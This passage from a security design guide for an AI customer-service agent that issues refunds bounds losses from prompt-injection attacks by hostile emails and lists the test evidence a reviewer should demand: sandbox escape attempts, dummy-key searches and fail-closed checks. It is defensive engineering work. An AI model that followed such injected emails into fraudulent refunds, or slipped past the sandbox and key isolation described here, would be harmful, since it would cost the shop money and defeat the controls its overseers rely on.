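The refund service limits the size of each automatic refund and the number per day. The greatest daily loss is the product of the two limits.

| Limit per refund | Refunds per day | Greatest loss per day | Over a three-day weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 200 | 10,000 euros | 30,000 euros |
| 20 euros | 40 | 800 euros | 2,400 euros |

This bound assumes that every automatic refund is fraudulent and that every other check has failed, including the carrier's report of a lost parcel, so the real loss should be much smaller. But the bound holds even if the shop has misjudged those checks, as long as the refund service counts correctly and nobody else can use the payment key.

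The attack-success rate doesn't appear in the calculation. If one hostile email in a hundred worked, an attacker would need about 4,000 emails to use up 40 refunds, and sending them costs almost nothing. With a more resistant model, the attacker has to send more mail and the shop has more time to notice. The loss grows with every day that nobody looks, which is why the last column is three times the one before it.

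Removing Python and the shell doesn't change the figure either, because an attacker with `refund_order` can reach the limit through valid calls alone. Removing them can affect whether the attacker can exceed the limit. The next table uses the stricter limits.

| | Limit and key inside the agent's process | Limit and key in a separate refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with `run_python` | no reliable bound, because code can use the key directly | 800 euros a day |
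| Agent without interpreters | 800 euros a day, if no other flaw lets code run | 800 euros a day |

In the right-hand column, the interpreters make no difference to the refund loss. They still matter for other losses, such as theft of the database password. A shop that wants to lose less through refunds has to lower the limits.

Lower limits make honest customers wait longer. On a day with 60 genuine claims, at least 20 people must wait for staff, along with everyone whose refund exceeds 20 euros. The shop can use its own records to set the limits, for example by allowing enough for a normal day's refunds and sending the rest to staff.

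The calculation covers only refunds. A reply that promises a customer 5,000 euros triggers no payment, but it may start an expensive dispute. The shop can reduce that risk by having the runtime write any sentence about money from the refund service's record and letting the model write the rest.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should accept a claim about the runtime only if the evidence for it comes from the version that will be deployed. The last column lists results that can be mistaken for evidence.

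| Claim | Evidence required | Sign of false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The model can reach only the approved tools | a build test that compares the tool names and parameters with an approved list, and scripted calls to unlisted tools | the prompt doesn't mention the other tools |
| No model text reaches an interpreter by accident | every search hit for an evaluator, with a traced input, and scripted values with quotation marks and leading dashes | a scanner reports no flaws |
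| The image contains only what the agent needs | a list of every executable in the final image, and a full test run in it | the image is small |
| One customer can't reach another's data | scripted calls for other customers' orders and files, with the result checked at the database and the mail server | the model refused when a tester asked |
| Checks fail closed | the same tests with the carrier's service, the refund counter and each other dependency switched off in turn | the checks work when everything is running |
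| The loss limit holds | simultaneous scripted refunds beyond the limit, with the total taken from the payment service | the limit appears in the agent's instructions |
| Generated code stays in its sandbox | attempts to read a forbidden file and contact a test server from inside, which succeed once the tester removes the control | a high score based on documentation |
| Secrets stay outside | a search of the sandbox's files, memory and environment for planted dummy keys | the vendor encrypts stored secrets |
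| The agent still does its job | completed tasks on a sample of past requests, compared with the old version | a low attack rate with no figure for completed work |
| Someone will notice an attack | a staged burst of refunds, timed until a person responds | the system keeps detailed logs |

Claims about the sandbox apply only to agents that run generated code, so the reviewer can skip that row for the customer-service agent. For every row, the reviewer should ask when the test last failed, because a suite that has never failed, even with a check switched off, may not be testing anything.

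The evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The team can keep the scripted tests in its build process, where they run on every change without calling a model, and repeat the slower work when a change makes it relevant.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new parameter on an old one | the trace to the sink, all scripted tests and the loss calculation |
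| A library or framework upgrade | the comparison of tool lists, the evaluator search and all scripted tests |
| A new base image, kernel or sandbox version | the list of executables and the sandbox tests |
| A new permitted website or a broader key | the network and credential tests, including uploads to an attacker's account on that site |
| Higher refund limits | the loss calculation and the test of simultaneous refunds |
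| A new program that reads the agent's files | the trace for each kind of file it opens |
| A new model or new standing instructions | live tests of completed work and resistance to injection |

The last row needs no new scripted tests, because a script replaces the model in those tests. If changing the model lets a forbidden action take effect, the runtime was relying on the old model to refuse it, and the missing check belongs in the runtime.
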